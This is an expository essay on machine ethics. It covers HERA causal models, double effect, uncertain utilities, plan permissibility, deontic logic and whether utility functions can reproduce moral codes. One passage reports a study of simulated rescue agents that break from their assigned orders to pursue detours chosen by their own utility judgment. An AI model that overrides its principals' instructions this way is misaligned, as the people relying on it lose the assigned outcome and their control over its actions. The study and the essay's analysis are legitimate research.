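Juno's developers couldn't agree on a solution, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights then have a utility of 0 and electricity use has a utility of −1. If electricity use is forced to be false in the model, the lights stay on and the people stay safe, so electricity use is a side effect and the house is permitted to evacuate them.

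This repair works, but a designer could use the same move to permit the lie, by giving the false belief a utility of 0 and adding a consequence "Mr. Smith is wronged" with the equation w := b and a utility of −1. The wrong would then be a side effect of the belief. A reason to accept the change for the house but not for the robot is that lights can run on free electricity, so the cost is separate from the light, whereas it is hard to see how Mr. Smith could believe the robot's lie without being deceived. But the software doesn't check this, and a designer who wants a particular verdict can often get it by splitting a consequence in two.

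#### Adding an option

A model can also give the wrong answer because double effect does not account for alternatives. Suppose the bystander could ring a bell that makes all six people leave the tracks. The utilitarian and Pareto principles would both forbid throwing the switch, since ringing the bell saves everyone. HERA's double effect would still permit throwing the switch, because its conditions compare the act only with not doing it, and the total is still 4.

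Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) has a condition that excludes this case. If an act has bad effects, the agent must prefer not to have to perform it, which they interpret to mean that the act is unavoidable. They also require the net utility to exceed a positive threshold γ, whereas HERA requires only that it exceed 0. With γ = 5, the trolley's total of 4 would be too low, so a designer who uses their version must also justify the choice of γ.

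Comparing options in pairs can produce a circular ranking. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that this can happen with three tuberculosis treatments under a counterfactual definition of harm. Treatment B is less harmful than A, and C is less harmful than B, but C is more harmful than A.

A simpler example shows how such a circle can arise. Suppose a third of patients do best on C, then B, then A. Another third do best on B, then A, then C, and the rest on A, then C, then B. Then two thirds do worse on A than on B, two thirds worse on B than on C, and two thirds worse on C than on A. Sawant and Stensrud prefer a definition based on expected utility, which can't produce circles. HERA avoids them by comparing every act with the same baseline of inaction.

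### When the utilities are uncertain

When a robot doesn't know what people value, Lindner and colleagues use a set of causal agency models that differ in their utilities, and they assign each model a probability. Their example is the Cake or Death problem, in which a robot can either bake a cake or kill three people and doesn't know which is good. The cake has a utility of 1 or −1, and the three deaths have a utility of 3 or −3, which makes four models, each with an initial probability of 0.25.

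The robot learns from praise and criticism. It assumes that people praise a thing with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it isn't, and criticize it with probability 0.8 if it is bad and 0.2 if it isn't. If someone praises a cake, the robot applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each model's probability by 0.8 if cakes are good in that model and by 0.2 if they aren't, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The two models in which cakes are good rise to 0.4 each, and the other two fall to 0.1 each. If someone then criticizes the killing, the model in which cakes are good and deaths are bad rises to 0.64.

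The robot's "belief in permissibility" is the total probability of the models in which a principle permits the act:

| Principle and act | At first | After praise for a cake | After criticism of the killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: bake | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Utilitarian: kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Double effect: bake | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Double effect: kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
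| Pareto: bake | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Pareto: kill | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Praise for a cake doesn't change the utilitarian's beliefs, because the deaths have the larger utility and determine which act is better. Under double effect, the same praise makes baking probably permissible. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing whether people with these moral views respond to new information in the same way.

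Belief in permissibility does not depend on how much is at stake. If the deaths had a utility of −3,000 instead of −3 in the models where they are bad, every number in the table would stay the same, whereas expected utility would change. A robot that is 60% sure that killing is permissible would still be 60% sure, although the possible mistake would be a thousand times worse. The measure is useful for deciding when to ask a person, but it would be a dangerous basis for acting without human input.

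### Extracting the reasons for a verdict

A robot's verdict is more useful if the robot can explain it. HERA's prototype robot, IMMANUEL, could already name the condition that an act violated. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (Lindner and Möllney, 2019) derives explanations from the logical form of the ethical principle.

Their example has one person on each track and uses a do-no-harm principle, which forbids an act if it causes a bad consequence. Let d2 be the death of the person on the side track. Throwing the switch is forbidden, and the program looks for two kinds of reason:

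- A sufficient reason is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the verdict. Here it is that d2 is bad and that s causes d2.
- A necessary reason is a smallest condition without which the verdict would change. That d2 is bad is one such reason, and that s causes d2 is another.

Sufficient reasons are the prime implicants of the formula for the verdict (the shortest conjunctions that imply it), and necessary reasons are its prime implicates (the shortest disjunctions that follow from it). The robot gives priority to a necessary reason that is also part of a sufficient one, an idea adapted from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes. It can then say that throwing the switch is impermissible because it causes the second person's death.

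Sometimes no such reason exists. If throwing the switch kills two people, either death is enough to forbid it, so neither is necessary, because preventing only one wouldn't change the verdict. The program must then give a longer explanation. It could also be slow. In 2019, it explained a do-no-harm verdict very quickly but took several minutes on a desktop computer to produce a double effect explanation for the same small case.

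These explanations also don't show how the utilities of two consequences compare, which is what a utilitarian would most want to know. The language can express that a consequence is good, bad or neutral, but it can't express that five deaths outweigh one.

An explanation also doesn't justify the model. When the robot says that refraining is permissible because it doesn't cause anyone's death, it is repeating the convention that refraining appears in no equation. Lindner and Möllney make a similar point about deontology, which in HERA forbids only acts that are bad in themselves. Their model permits throwing the switch because s has a utility of 0, although textbooks often say that deontology forbids it. A designer who believes that throwing the switch and killing the person are the same act can get the textbook verdict by giving s a negative utility.

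### From single acts to plans

Judging each step of a plan separately can forbid a harmless first step that looks bad on its own, such as spending money that later earns more. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel therefore apply the principles to whole sequences of actions in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019). They assign utilities to actions and to facts such as "the five are alive", and a plan's utility is the sum of the utilities of the facts in its final state. They use the agent's goals in place of its intentions.

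The main new case is the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a big man off a bridge stops the trolley and saves five people. The utilitarian principle permits the push because pushing has a total utility of 4 and not pushing has −4. Double effect forbids it because the push itself has a utility of −1 and the man's death is a means to saving the five. The death counts as a means because, if the program removes the fact "the man is dead on the track" from the push's effects, he stays on the bridge and the five die.

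That result depends on using a single fact to represent both where the man is and whether he is alive. If a designer separates the two, his body on the track stops the trolley and his death is a further effect of the collision. His death is then no longer a means, and the plan is forbidden only because pushing him has a utility of −1. If the push had a utility of 0, double effect would permit the plan. The same kind of split rescued the people in the smart home.

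Plans also make causes harder to find. Suppose a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. Removing the light from either one still leaves enough to see by. The program therefore has to consider removing effects from every combination of actions. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking a plan under double effect is co-NP-complete, so a violation is easy to confirm but may be very hard to find.

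The utilitarian principle is the simplest of the three for single acts, but it is even harder to check for plans. To show that a plan is permissible, the program has to show that no other plan could reach a better state. This problem is PSPACE-complete, and PSPACE contains all of co-NP and is believed by most computer scientists to be harder. The deontological principle requires only a quick check of each action in the plan.

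This analysis assumes that every action has a certain result. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* drops that assumption and evaluates the same plan under several moral theories. In one example, Hal, a diabetic, can wait two hours for an insulin delivery, with a 16% chance of surviving, or steal insulin from his neighbour Carla. If each death has a utility of −10, waiting has an expected utility of −8.4 and stealing has −5. Stealing is therefore the better choice under a utilitarian theory, while waiting is better under a theory that rejects any chance of breaking the law.

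The designer can rank the theories or leave them tied, in which case the planner uses hypothetical retrospection. In a longer version of the example, one theory considers only harm to Hal and another only harm to Carla. With the same utilities throughout, the planner chose a plan that put Carla at no risk when her theory ranked first, but one that put her at some risk when Hal's ranked first or the two were tied.

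Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, study what happens when a planning agent applies such principles in the middle of a task. Their agents drive a rescue vehicle through 1,000 simulated emergencies, each with five victims, and have orders to rescue one particular person before a deadline. The utility of a state is

U = 100 · rescued + 50 · carrying − 100 · dead − hazard exposure − time.

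A utilitarian agent detours to a nearby victim whenever picking that person up gives a state with higher utility. When crossing dangerous ground took no extra time, this agent completed its assigned rescue in 63.3% of cases, compared with 100% for an agent that only followed orders. An agent that combined the utilitarian test with a ban on entering hazard zones did so in 50.7%. A "dutiful" agent, which also checked that a detour would leave enough time for the assigned victim, did so in 81.1% and rescued more people on average than the agent without that check (1.54 compared with 1.36).

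Muñoz-Avila and colleagues see the results as evidence that keeping commitments is a separate part of moral reasoning, but the results also fit a simpler explanation. The utilitarian test counts points only up to the moment of pickup, so it includes the 50 points for having a new victim on board but can miss the 100 points lost when the assigned victim dies later. A planner that compared final states would count both. The dutiful agent rescued more victims, which suggests that the agents without its check often failed by the utilitarian standard too.

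## Defining obligation by utility in deontic logic

HERA works out a verdict for each option in a model. Deontic logic, the logic of "ought" and "may", expresses such verdicts as formulas, which a theorem prover can combine with others to derive further obligations. The logic adds an operator O to propositional logic, where O(A) means that A is obligatory. A is forbidden when O(¬A) is true, permissible when O(¬A) is false, and optional when neither O(A) nor O(¬A) is true.

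The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) treats von Wright's work of 1951 as the start of the modern field. Ernst Mally had tried in 1926, but in his system whatever ought to be the case turned out to be the case. The usual benchmark today is standard deontic logic, which adds three principles to propositional logic:

- If A is a theorem, so is O(A).
- If A → B and A are both obligatory, so is B.
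- If A is obligatory, ¬A is not.

### Truth in all the best worlds

On the standard reading, O(A) is true when A is true in all the best worlds. Only two worlds fit the trolley story, w2 with one death and w7 with five. The bystander throws the switch in w2, the better world, so she ought to throw it. If all eight worlds counted, w4 and w8 would tie for best because nobody dies in either. The bystander throws the switch in w4 but not in w8, so throwing it would be optional.

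The one person also dies in w2, so it ought to be that he dies. Arthur Prior found the same oddity in 1958. If Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed, then Smith has been robbed in all the best worlds, so Smith ought to have been robbed. David Lewis's answer, quoted at length in Cariani's *Deontic Logic and Natural Language*, is to make obligations conditional. B is obligatory given A when B holds in the best of the worlds where A holds. Nobody ought to be robbed, but given a robbery, the best remaining worlds are ones where somebody helps. Likewise, the one person's death is obligatory only given that the tracks leave no way to save everyone.

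These definitions use utilities only to rank worlds, so an ordinal scale is enough. Unconditional obligations depend only on which worlds rank highest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard deontic logic needs only a complete and transitive ranking of worlds.

Defining obligation as what holds in the best worlds also requires a best world to exist, and sometimes none does. Suppose a donor with unlimited money can save any finite number of lives, and saving more is always better. Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, replaces the best worlds with a threshold: A is obligatory when it holds in some world and in every world at least as good as that one. The donor then ought to save at least a hundred people, at least a thousand, and so on. She can meet any one of these obligations but not all of them, because she can save only finitely many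 people.

Goble also shows that allowing some worlds to be incomparable gives a weaker logic in which obligations can conflict. Suppose someone has promised one friend that they will meet Jones now and another friend that they won't. If neither outcome is at least as good as the other, the threshold rule makes both meeting and not meeting Jones obligatory. Numeric utilities can't represent this case, because one of any two numbers is always at least as large as the other. If the two outcomes get the same utility, meeting Jones is optional. A designer who starts with a utility function and uses this rule therefore rules out such conflicts before considering any particular case.

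### Ross's paradox

In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross noticed a strange inference. Let p mean that someone posts a letter and b that she burns it. The formula p → (p ∨ b) is a theorem, so O(p → (p ∨ b)) is too, and by the second principle O(p) implies O(p ∨ b). This means that if she ought to post the letter, she ought to post it or burn it. The best-world reading gives the same result, because every world where she posts the letter is a world where she posts it or burns it.

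It seems wrong that a duty to post a letter, O(p), should imply a duty to post or burn it, O(p ∨ b), which a robot could fulfil by burning the letter. But O(p) still holds, so a robot must post the letter to meet all its obligations. The derived formula causes problems if a program passes it on without O(p), or if an auditor scores a robot by the share of its obligations that it meets, since burning the letter would then earn partial credit.

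Defenders of the inference say the conclusion is true but misleading. Ralph Wedgwood argues that people normally say the most informative thing they can, so someone who says "post it or burn it" suggests that she isn't in a position to say "post it". Cariani replies that the effect doesn't behave like other suggestions of this kind.

Kai von Fintel attributes the problem to the word "or", which often signals a choice. "You may sleep on the sofa or in the guest room" normally means that you may do either. Standard deontic logic can't simply adopt this as a rule, because it already makes A ∨ B permissible whenever A is, for any B. If the permissibility of A ∨ B also implied that of B, everything would be permissible as soon as one thing was. Cariani also doubts the diagnosis, because "or" signals a choice with other uses of "must" too, yet Ross's inference sounds much less wrong there. For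 example, "The letter must be in the drawer, so it must be in the drawer or in the bin" is pointless but hardly false.

These judgments aren't very stable. *Deontic modality based on preference* opens with Ross's inference as an example of wavering intuitions about simple deontic principles. But if the inference's conclusion is false, obligation can't mean truth in all the best worlds.

### Comparing a formula with its negation

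Goble instead proposes that A is obligatory when A is better than ¬A. This leaves open how to compare formulas that are true in many worlds. In *A logic of good, should, and would. I* (1990), he requires every available world where A is true to be better than every available world where A is false. A reviewer objected that hardly anything meets this standard. Someone may have a duty to wake a friend at seven even though some ways of waking him, such as throwing a bucket of cold water on him, are worse than letting him sleep.

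Using average utility relaxes the requirement, because an unlikely bad way of doing A barely lowers A's average. *Deontic Modals and Probabilities* (Cariani, 2016) counts Goble's *Utilitarian deontic logic* (1996) among the works that explain "ought" through expected value. Under Jeffrey's averaging rule, A is obligatory when its desirability, Des(A), is greater than Des(¬A).

Suppose posting the letter has a utility of 10, burning it −10 and doing neither 0, and the three are equally likely.

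| Formula | Utilities of its worlds | Average |
|---|---|---|
| p | 10 | 10 |
| ¬p | −10, 0 | −5 |
| p ∨ b | 10, −10 | 0 |
| ¬(p ∨ b) | 0 | 0 |

Posting the letter is obligatory because its average utility is 10, while that of not posting it is −5. But "post it or burn it" has the same average as its negation, so the disjunction isn't obligatory and Ross's inference fails.

The failure depends on the numbers, however. If burning has a utility of −9, the average for p ∨ b rises to 0.5 and the unwanted obligation returns. It also returns if burning stays at −10 but the person is reliable, with a probability of 0.8 for posting the letter and 0.1 for each of the other two outcomes. The average for p ∨ b is then (8 − 1) / 0.9, or about 7.8. Ross's conclusion sounds no better when the person is reliable, so averages don't seem to capture what is wrong with it. The 1990 rule does better here because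 it blocks the inference whenever burning the letter is worse than leaving it alone, regardless of the exact utilities and probabilities.

If burning the letter has a utility of −11, the averaging rule fails in another way. The average for p ∨ b falls to −0.5, which is less than the 0 for doing neither, so the person ought to do neither. She also still ought to post the letter, because 10 is greater than −5.5, the average for not posting it. The rule never makes a formula and its own negation obligatory, but it can make two formulas obligatory that are never true together.

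### What is lost without inheritance

Ross's inference relies on a principle philosophers call inheritance, under which O(A) implies O(B) whenever A implies B. Without this principle, a program can't derive an obligation to lock the door from an obligation to post a letter and lock the door. It also can't reason from a goal to the steps the goal requires.

The letter case shows the problem this creates for permissions. With the original utilities, ¬p is forbidden, but doing neither is optional and therefore permissible. Someone who leaves the letter on her desk has done something permissible (she neither posted nor burned it) and something forbidden (she didn't post it). The two formulas aren't equivalent, so this doesn't violate the requirement that equivalent formulas have equal utilities. But a robot could accept or reject the same act depending on which true description it checks.

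Some philosophers think inheritance should fail anyway. In Frank Jackson's story, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book, but if he agrees to do it, he won't write the review. Jackson judges that the professor ought to accept and write, but denies that he ought to accept. Cariani points out that the same judgments hold even if the professor is only very unlikely to write the review.

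Suppose a written review has a utility of 10, accepting without writing has a utility of −10, and declining has a utility of 0. The professor accepts half the time and writes one review for every ten he accepts. "Accept and write" has an average utility of 10, and its negation has an average of (0.45 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0) / 0.95, or about −4.7, so he ought to accept and write. But accepting has an average of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, which is less than the 0 for declining, so he also ought to decline. This result is useful to someone deciding whether to ask him for a review, but it is less satisfactory as an account of his duties, because he can escape the duty to accept by being lazy.

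Von Fintel objects that "he ought to accept and write, but he ought not to accept" sounds like a contradiction. In his view, mentioning the writing draws attention to possibilities that people ignore when they consider only whether he should accept, so the two judgments concern different sets of worlds. Cariani concedes that opponents of inheritance, himself included, have said little about why the sentence sounds contradictory.

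Linguistic evidence also supports inheritance. If having to bring wine implies having to bring alcohol, then "you don't have to bring alcohol" implies "you don't have to bring wine". Linguists commonly use implications of this kind to explain where English allows the word "any", as in "you don't have to bring any alcohol". Rejecting inheritance means losing that explanation. Cariani answers that "any" also occurs where no such implication holds, as in "it's fifty percent likely that Mary didn't eat any of the cookies". This weakens the argument but doesn't provide another explanation of where "any" is allowed.

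*Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* proposes a replacement principle that anything better than something permitted is also permitted. A program can use it to draw some conclusions about new cases, but these depend on the ranking of formulas rather than on logical implication. With the averages above, "not posted" can be forbidden at −5 while "neither posted nor burned" is permitted at 0, even though the second implies the first. The proposal leaves open which kind of preference should determine the ranking.

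### Horty's logic of agency

The formulas so far don't distinguish between what ought to happen and what somebody ought to do. Horty (2001), in *Agency and deontic logic*, draws this distinction by combining deontic logic with a logic of agency. At each moment, several histories (complete courses of events) are possible, and an action narrows them to a smaller set. An agent sees to it that A when A is true in every history that the chosen action leaves open. A stricter version also requires that A could have been false, so that nobody sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4.

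Utilities are assigned to complete histories. An obvious proposal is that an agent ought to do something when the agent does it in all the best histories. *Session 10*, a set of lecture notes from Ruhr University Bochum, gives an example that this proposal handles correctly. If Albert tries his hardest, he either wins a medal (utility 8) or performs well without winning one (utility 5). If he does just enough to get by, the utility is 2. It ought to be that Albert wins, because he wins in the best history. But it isn't the case that he ought to see to it that he wins, because no action of his guarantees a medal. He ought to see to it that he tries his hardest.

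#### The gambling problem

The proposal fails when the best history can be reached only through a risky choice. For example, an agent with $5 might have to choose between keeping it and betting it on a coin toss that either doubles it or loses it.

| | Agent would win | Agent would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | $10 | $0 |
| Keep the money | $5 | $5 |

In the best history, the agent gambles and wins. It therefore ought to be that the agent gambles, even if the chance of winning is one in a million. Yet few people would say that the agent ought to gamble, since the best history depends on luck, which the agent can't choose.

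Horty therefore compares actions instead of single histories. One action dominates another if its result is at least as good in every circumstance and better in at least one. When the agent has finitely many actions, the rule is:

an agent ought to see to it that A if and only if every undominated action guarantees A.

Gambling is better if the agent would win, and keeping the money is better if the agent would lose, so neither action dominates and the agent has no duty to do either. If the losing bet returned the stake, gambling would pay $10 or $5 and would dominate keeping the money, so the agent ought to gamble. If gambling still paid $10 or nothing but declining paid $10, declining would dominate, so the agent ought to decline. The best-history rule does not settle the choice in this last case, because winning the gamble also yields $10 and the best histories therefore include both choices.

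In the trolley case, throwing the switch is certain to yield a utility of −1 and refraining yields −5, so throwing it dominates. This result matches HERA's utilitarian principle. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) applies the dominance definition to the obligations of autonomous vehicles.

*Agency and obligation* reports that an earlier version of Horty's operator satisfies inheritance. The later version does too, so Ross's paradox returns. If every undominated action guarantees that the agent posts the letter, then every undominated action also guarantees that she posts it or burns it. His account does avoid the conflict over Professor Procrastinate. When the invitation arrives, accepting leads to a utility of 10 or −10, and declining leads to 0. Neither action dominates the other, and accepting doesn't guarantee a review, so the professor has no duty yet to accept, to decline, or to accept and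 write the review.

The operator also makes every theorem obligatory, because every action guarantees that all theorems are true. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) distinguishes several principles that could exclude such empty duties. One requires that the agent be able to refrain from fulfilling the obligation.

#### Whose value, and whose knowledge

Bartha (2002), in *Agency and Deontic Logic*, a review of Horty's book, objects that the gambling example counts only the gambler's money. The bookmaker loses whatever she wins. If both people count equally and utility is proportional to money, all the histories are equally good and the example fails. Bartha suggests repairing it with a decision about research that could bring everyone cheap energy or cause a nuclear disaster.

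Bartha's broader complaint, which is harder to repair, is that Horty gives each history a single value for everyone. Horty can then prove that when a group makes an optimal choice, each member's part in it is optimal too. His theory therefore can't represent the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither betrayed than if both did. Bartha would let the ranking of histories vary from one agent to another and leave some histories unranked. A utilitarian can accept Horty's single value, but it doesn't suit a designer who wants to model a bargain between people with different interests.

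Dominance also does not depend on what the agent knows. Suppose the coin has already landed heads under a cup, and the agent wins $10 by calling it correctly. Calling heads guarantees $10, so it dominates keeping the $5. By dominance, then, the agent ought to call heads even though she doesn't know how the coin landed. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) adds knowledge operators to handle puzzles that Horty later raised about gambles and information.

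### Rankings, dominance and averages

The accounts differ on a case from Cariani. A rescuer can take a red pill, a blue pill or neither. The pill that matches her genes gives her the energy to save ten people, and the other makes her faint, so she saves nobody. Without a pill she saves nine. Each genetic type has a probability of one half, and she can't find out which is hers. Most people think she should refuse the pills.

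Now suppose she would save only four people without a pill. The order of the outcomes stays the same, since four is still between zero and ten.

| Account | What it needs | Nine saved without a pill | Four saved without a pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best worlds | a ranking of worlds | take a pill | take a pill |
| Every A-world better than every ¬A-world | a ranking of worlds | no duty either way | no duty either way |
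| Dominance | a ranking of results within each circumstance | no duty either way | no duty either way |
| Averages | an interval scale and probabilities | refuse | take a pill |

In the best worlds the rescuer takes the pill that suits her genetic type, so under the best-world reading she ought to take a pill, but which one is left open. Dominance avoids this mistake but gives no guidance, because each of the three actions is best or second best for one genetic type and no action beats refusal for both. Dominance requires less than a full ranking of results, since it only compares results within each genetic type.

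Only the rule that compares averages supports refusal when refusal would save nine people, because a pill saves five on average. When refusal would save four, the same rule favours a pill. The rule needs an interval scale because it depends on the distances between outcomes. On an ordinal scale, nine and four would be equally good labels for the middle outcome.

The other accounts use only the order of the numbers, not the distances between them. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) starts from models of agency without utilities and investigates how to turn them into utilitarian models in which the same formulas are true. A designer who has only a ranking can therefore still reason about obligations, unless she needs the logic to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss.

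Cariani wants probabilities in the semantics of "ought" but rejects expected value as an account of what the word means. People who follow different theories of rational choice can disagree about the pills, and he argues that the meaning of "ought" shouldn't make any coherent theory of rational choice inconsistent. If "ought" meant "has the higher expected value", a very cautious rescuer who said she ought to refuse the pills even when refusal saved only four people would be contradicting herself rather than defending a different attitude to risk. The objection has less force against a program, whose designer may define O as she likes. But a hospital's rule book that says what nurses "ought" to do wasn't written with her definition in mind, so translating it into formulas with O could add or remove duties.

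## Which moral judgments a utility function can reproduce

Deontic logic starts from a ranking of worlds and derives what someone ought to do. Philosophers who "consequentialize" a moral theory do the reverse, starting with the theory's verdicts and looking for a ranking of outcomes that produces them. Even a theory of strict duties then becomes an instruction to bring about the best outcome. Some claim this works for every plausible theory. If they are right, giving a machine a utility function doesn't by itself rule out any plausible moral view.

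### Grounds for the claim

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences over histories, which are full records of its actions and observations, if the preferences are complete and transitive and the histories are countable (someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on). Because a history includes the agent's acts, its utility can depend on how many moral rules the agent breaks and how serious they are. For example, if lying lowers utility by 1 and letting someone come to harm lowers it by 10, a robot will lie to an attacker who asks where his victim is. Without the numbers, the robot would have no way to choose between the two rules.

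The book then gives each gamble the average utility of its outcomes and concludes that an agent needs only complete and transitive preferences. But a ranking of histories fixes only the order of the utilities. Suppose the harm has utility −10 and avoiding both the lie and the harm has utility 0, so that a 50% chance of harm averages −5. That gamble is better than a certain lie if the lie has utility −9, but worse if the lie has utility −1, even though the lie ranks above the harm in both cases. The argument therefore shows that a utility function can match someone's judgments about outcomes that are sure to happen, but doesn't show that it can match their judgments about risk.

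The philosophical version goes back to a method that James Dreier published in 1993. As *Going Algorithmic* explains, the consequentializer counts whatever features of an act a theory treats as morally relevant among the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, then "a promise has been broken" becomes a bad consequence. This requires a broad notion of consequences, on which one consequence of telling a lie is that someone has lied. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that the method can give every remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts, a claim he calls the deontic equivalence thesis. Because the thesis covers only plausible theories, its defenders can dismiss a theory that can't be consequentialized as implausible.

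Zarathustra Goertzel's conjecture is broader. "I believe each ethical paradigm can embed the others", he writes in the README on Ecosyste.ms. The README points to an outline for embedding each of deontology, virtue ethics and utilitarianism in the other two. The forum post *Ethical frameworks are isomorphic* gives an informal version. The rule "don't murder" becomes the virtue of being someone who doesn't murder, and a set of virtues becomes the rules that would produce the same behaviour. To turn rules into a consequentialist goal, one predicts the result of following them and calls that the desired outcome.

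Goertzel has no formal proof of his conjecture and doesn't know how easy one would be. He cites Martha Nussbaum's observation that Kantians and utilitarians also deal with virtues, but this shows only that the theories share some subject matter. A precise version of the conjecture would also have to define "embed". If it means only "give the same verdicts", then a short construction can turn rules or virtues into utilities.

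### The trivial construction

Let S be a choice situation and R(S) the set of options that a theory permits in it. Define

u(x, S) = 1 if x is in R(S), and 0 otherwise.

An agent who maximizes u may choose any option in R(S) and no others, as long as the theory permits at least one. If a deontologist forbids pushing the man off the footbridge, pushing gets 0 and not pushing gets 1. If she permits both options at the switch, both get 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* calls the general method the Footian Procedure. The procedure ranks the outcomes of permissible acts above those of impermissible ones and, where the theory considers some acts morally better than others, ranks their outcomes in the same order.

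The construction can reproduce the verdicts of any moral code, even one that permits lying only on Tuesdays, but it can't predict them, because one has to know the verdicts before assigning the numbers. If a situation offers three options, a code could permit any of seven non-empty sets of them. Ten such situations allow 7^10, or about 282 million, possible codes, and the construction produces a utility function for each. Knowing a code's verdicts in nine of the situations therefore leaves all seven possibilities open for the tenth.

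The reverse construction is just as easy. *Going Algorithmic* describes Benjamin Sachs's proposal to turn a consequentialist theory into a list of DOs and DON'Ts, one for each verdict. Shelly Kagan dismissed a similar list as a shopping list. A commenter on the forum post compares such rules to a lookup table and asks what process produced the entries.

The claim that a utility function can reproduce a moral code has content only if something restricts the function. One natural restriction is that an option keeps the same utility whatever else is available. Suppose there are three options. A code can permit one or both options from each of the three pairs, and any of seven nonempty sets when all three are available, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 possible codes. There are only 13 ways to rank three options, including ties, so a utility function under this restriction can reproduce only 13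 of those codes.

### Utilities that stay fixed across menus

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, works out which codes survive. He identifies each option with the world it would bring about. A theory counts as consequentialist if its permissible options are always the best ones on a single complete ranking of worlds, which is the same for every agent and every menu. He proves that this is equivalent to three conditions together:

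- **Agent neutrality:** what is permissible from a given menu doesn't depend on who is choosing.
- **No dilemmas:** every menu contains a permissible option.
- **Dominance:** if x is permissible and y is forbidden in one menu, then y is forbidden in every menu that contains x.

The proof builds the ranking from pairs, counting y as at least as good as x if y is permissible when x and y are the only options. Since there are no dilemmas, any two worlds are comparable. To show transitivity, suppose that y is at least as good as x, and z at least as good as y, but z is not at least as good as x. Then z is forbidden when the choice is between x and z, so by dominance it is also forbidden when all three are available. But then y must be forbidden when all three are available, because otherwise dominance would forbid z when the choice is between y and z. By the same reasoning, x is forbidden too.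 No option is then permissible, which contradicts the assumption that there are no dilemmas.

Some ordinary judgments violate dominance. An aid worker might think that people should take as much food as they can without taking the largest ration. From a small ration (A) and a medium one (B), they should take A. If there is also a large ration (C), they should take B. No fixed utility function can reproduce both choices, because the first requires u(A) > u(B) and the second requires u(B) > u(A).

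The consequentializer can reply that these descriptions of the outcomes are incomplete because they omit whether the ration taken was the largest on the table. Let rations A, B and C have utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and subtract 5 for taking the largest one available. When only A and B are available, A totals 1 and B totals 2 − 5 = −3, so A is best. When all three are available, the totals are 1, 2 and −2, so B is best. The function also predicts that people should take B when only B and C are available, and the aid worker would agree.

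This is a good reply because the aid worker objects to taking the largest ration. But a designer could also add a separate atom for every option in every menu, which leads back to the trivial construction. Brown objects that if value depends on the menu, no single ranking is the one to maximize, because comparisons between outcomes in different menus never affect a verdict and can go either way. A designer can accept several rankings that give the same verdicts, but losing the predictions is a more serious problem.

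Moral options, which allow people to choose between helping others and looking after themselves, cause a related difficulty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has two painkiller tablets and needs both to stop her own pain. Two strangers are in equal pain and need one tablet each. It seems that she may keep the tablets or give one to each stranger. She could also give one tablet to a stranger and throw the other away. That seems wrong if she could help both strangers, but permissible if the only alternative is to keep the tablets. So keeping them must have the same utility as helping both strangers and the same utility as helping one, but helping both must have a higher utility than helping one, which is impossible.

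A theory called Schefflerian utilitarianism handles the case with two rankings. One counts only other people's utility, and the other counts everyone's but gives the agent's own ten times the weight. An act is forbidden only if some alternative is better on both. If relief from pain is worth 1 to each person, the scores are:

| Option | Others' utility | Everyone's, with the agent's × 10 |
|---|---|---|
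| Keep both tablets | 0 | 10 |
| Help two strangers | 2 | 2 |
| Help one, waste a tablet | 1 | 1 |

Helping two scores higher than helping one in both columns, but keeping the tablets does not, so the theory gives the right verdicts. The encyclopedia describes the multiplier of ten as seemingly arbitrary but still counts the theory as consequentialist. Brown says that theories of this kind violate dominance and so fall outside his definition. Much of the dispute about whether every plausible theory has a consequentialist counterpart comes from such differences over what a counterpart may contain.

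A designer can also keep one fixed function and change the rule that turns numbers into verdicts. Brown's example is a theory that permits any option with at least 80% of the well-being of the best one. If the options have well-being of 100, 80 and 120, the option with 80 is forbidden because it falls below 96, which is 80% of 120. If they have 100, 80 and 60, it is permissible. Applying the 80% rule to well-being totals reproduces these verdicts, though no maximizer can. The rule requires a scale with a fixed zero. Adding 100 to every number in the first set gives 200, 180 and 220, and all three options are then permissible.

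### Equal treatment and additive utilities

An additive assignment fails on an even simpler pattern. Two patients are equally ill, and an official thinks it unfair to treat only one of them. She ranks "both are treated" and "neither is treated" above each of the unequal outcomes, so their combined utility must be larger than that of the two unequal outcomes. But an additive assignment makes the two sums equal, as with the two village doctors. Her ranking alone therefore rules out every additive assignment, no matter how much better she judges one outcome to be than another.

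Many people would reject the official's ranking, since treating neither patient helps nobody. The additive function still fails, because it is supposed to reproduce her judgments whether or not they are right. The better reply is that consequentialists needn't value an outcome by adding up the values of its parts. Brown calls the assumption that they must "atomism" and, following G. E. Moore, rejects it. A weighted goal can represent the official's concern. Let x mean that the first patient is treated and y that the second is, so that x ↔ y is true when both or neither are treated. If each patient treated adds 1 and x ↔ y adds 3, treating both is worth 5, treating neither is worth 3, and treating only one is worth 1.

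### Dilemmas and incomparable options

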